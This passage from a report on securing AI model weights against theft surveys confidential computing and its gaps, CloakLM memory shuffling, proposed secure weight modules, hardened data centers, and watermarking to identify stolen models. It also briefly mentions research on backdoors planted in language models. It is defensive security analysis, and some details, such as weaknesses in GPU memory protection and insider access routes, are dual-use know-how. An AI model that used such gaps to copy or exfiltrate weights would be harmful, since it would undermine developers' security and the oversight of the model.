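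Participants in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked confidential computing fourth among their security priorities. Several large cloud companies and chipmakers already sell hardware for it. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it to the machines that serve their models. The effort has focused on serving, although training clusters handle checkpoints and new methods that are just as sensitive.

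Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which confidential computing added roughly 10% to 20% to response times, and say that most model serving still runs without it. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell processors, confidential computing controls who can read the GPU memory but doesn't encrypt its contents, so someone with access to the hardware beneath those controls might still recover the weights. The protection also doesn't cover ordinary network links between racks, and a single machine without it leaves a gap.

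Jain and colleagues have a reason to emphasise these gaps, because their own system is meant to fill one of them. But Gekker and colleagues are also cautious about the technology, which they do not think can withstand a sustained attack by a leading state. Even advanced versions rely on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them may expose the weights.

Confidential computing may also make a theft harder to investigate. Two obstacles to its wider use, according to Gekker and colleagues, are a shortage of monitoring tools that work inside the protected area and uncertainty about how to respond to an incident without looking inside. A company that adopts it could therefore improve its defence against information disclosure but weaken its defence against repudiation.

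#### CloakLM

CloakLM is software that makes a copy of GPU memory harder to turn back into a working model. Serving programs normally store weights in long continuous stretches of memory in a predictable order, which helps a thief who has the raw data but no record of where each part is stored. CloakLM shuffles the loading order of the model's layers and scatters the data across the memory. It also fills spare capacity on the link to the processor with harmless traffic, which slows copying over that link. The serving program keeps a record of where everything is, so it can run the model as usual.

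Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on three open models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. For the smallest model, CloakLM reduced the continuous share of the memory layout from 91% to 2%. They then tried to rebuild models from copied memory, assuming that the attacker knew the model's design and had one correct answer to check against. They rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it.

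The evidence about the link to the processor is weaker. The team lacked the equipment for this attack, so they simulated it in software, using a small model that sorted inputs into two classes. The rebuilt model was about 90% accurate without CloakLM and about 50% accurate with the shuffling, which is close to guessing. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which is still not much time for a security team to react.

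Shuffling adds little delay. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in the model's answers when shuffling was occasional, although frequent shuffling did slow the system. Loading took 9 seconds longer for the smallest model and 36 seconds longer for the largest, or a little over a second per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes longer to start, unless its processors could load in parallel.

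Jain and colleagues want CloakLM to make rebuilding the model cost a thief at least as much as training a similar one, but they don't promise secrecy. An eight-hour test can't show that it meets that goal, and the attacks in the test relied on an orderly memory layout. The researchers accept that determined attackers may find ways around the defence. CloakLM also assumes that the serving computer is secure. An intruder who takes over the computer's operating system, or an insider who can read the memory map, can defeat the protection. CloakLM therefore does little against the stolen credentials and disloyal employees in the earlier cases.

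### Hardware built to hold weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a stronger barrier, a secure weight module. This sealed device would store the weights and do all the computation on them, so they would never need to leave it in readable form. Outside programs could send requests and receive answers, but do little else. Companies already protect their most important cryptographic keys in similar devices, but those perform fairly simple calculations. A weight module would need something close to a full AI processor inside the seal.

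The module's advantage over confidential computing is its simplicity. It would have no general-purpose operating system and would permit only a few operations, so an attacker would have fewer components to target. Engineers might also be able to prove some of its security properties mathematically, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

Nobody has tested a complete module because none exists. Gekker and colleagues suggest a target of less than 10% performance loss. They report that leading firms estimate it would take 18 months to four years to develop resistance to tampering by states, and they expect the whole module to be several years from production. Its makers would also have to decide who holds the keys and how to update the module safely.

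Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, because customers still need to see answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting the detail in each answer, adding carefully measured noise and watching for suspicious patterns of queries. They call the leakage of information through answers an open problem, and say it must be solved to get the module's full benefit.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two other ways to tie a model to particular hardware. One uses a physical fingerprint unique to each chip, so that the model runs correctly only on the matching chip and a copied file would be of little use. The other builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors, so there might be no file on the serving machine to copy. But every new version of the model would then need new chips, which would be expensive for developers that release several models a year.

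All these devices protect the weights only once the weights are inside them. Before that, a developer has to train the model, save checkpoints and move the finished weights into the hardware, and a thief who copies the weights during this time can run them elsewhere.

A developer could instead secure the whole building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities for serving models at SL5, the highest of its security levels. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses links that physically allow data to flow only one way. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software, a serious restriction for a company that changes its products every week.

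### Identifying a stolen model

After a theft, an owner who suspects that someone else is running the model can check for a fingerprint or a watermark. A fingerprint is a pattern the model already has, such as the way it answers certain unusual questions. A watermark is a pattern the owner adds, either to the weights or to the model's behaviour. For example, the owner might train the model to give a particular odd answer to each of several secret prompts, then try those prompts on the suspect model.

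A few matches can be strong evidence. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of giving each secret answer, and the chances were independent, it would match five out of five by accident about once in 10 billion tries. Five matches would therefore show that the suspect model probably came from the owner's, but not who took it, unless the owner had put a different mark in each copy.

Adding a watermark takes some extra training, which could slightly change how the model behaves. A watermark made of secret prompts and answers also becomes much less useful once the owner reveals the prompts in a public dispute, since other thieves can then block them. Researchers usually test whether a watermark survives further training or compression, but one that survives one set of changes may not survive others. A watermark made of secret prompts works much like a backdoor, and Souly and colleagues found that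 further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors they had planted.

Mistral's leaked model is the only public example of watermarking among the earlier cases. The company traced the leak to a customer, but its chief executive did not say whether it used the watermark to do so. The model stayed in circulation even though the leak was traced.

Identifying a stolen copy is most useful against a company that sells access to it under another name, because the owner can query the copy and may be able to take the company to court. The owner can't query a copy that a spy agency runs on a private network.
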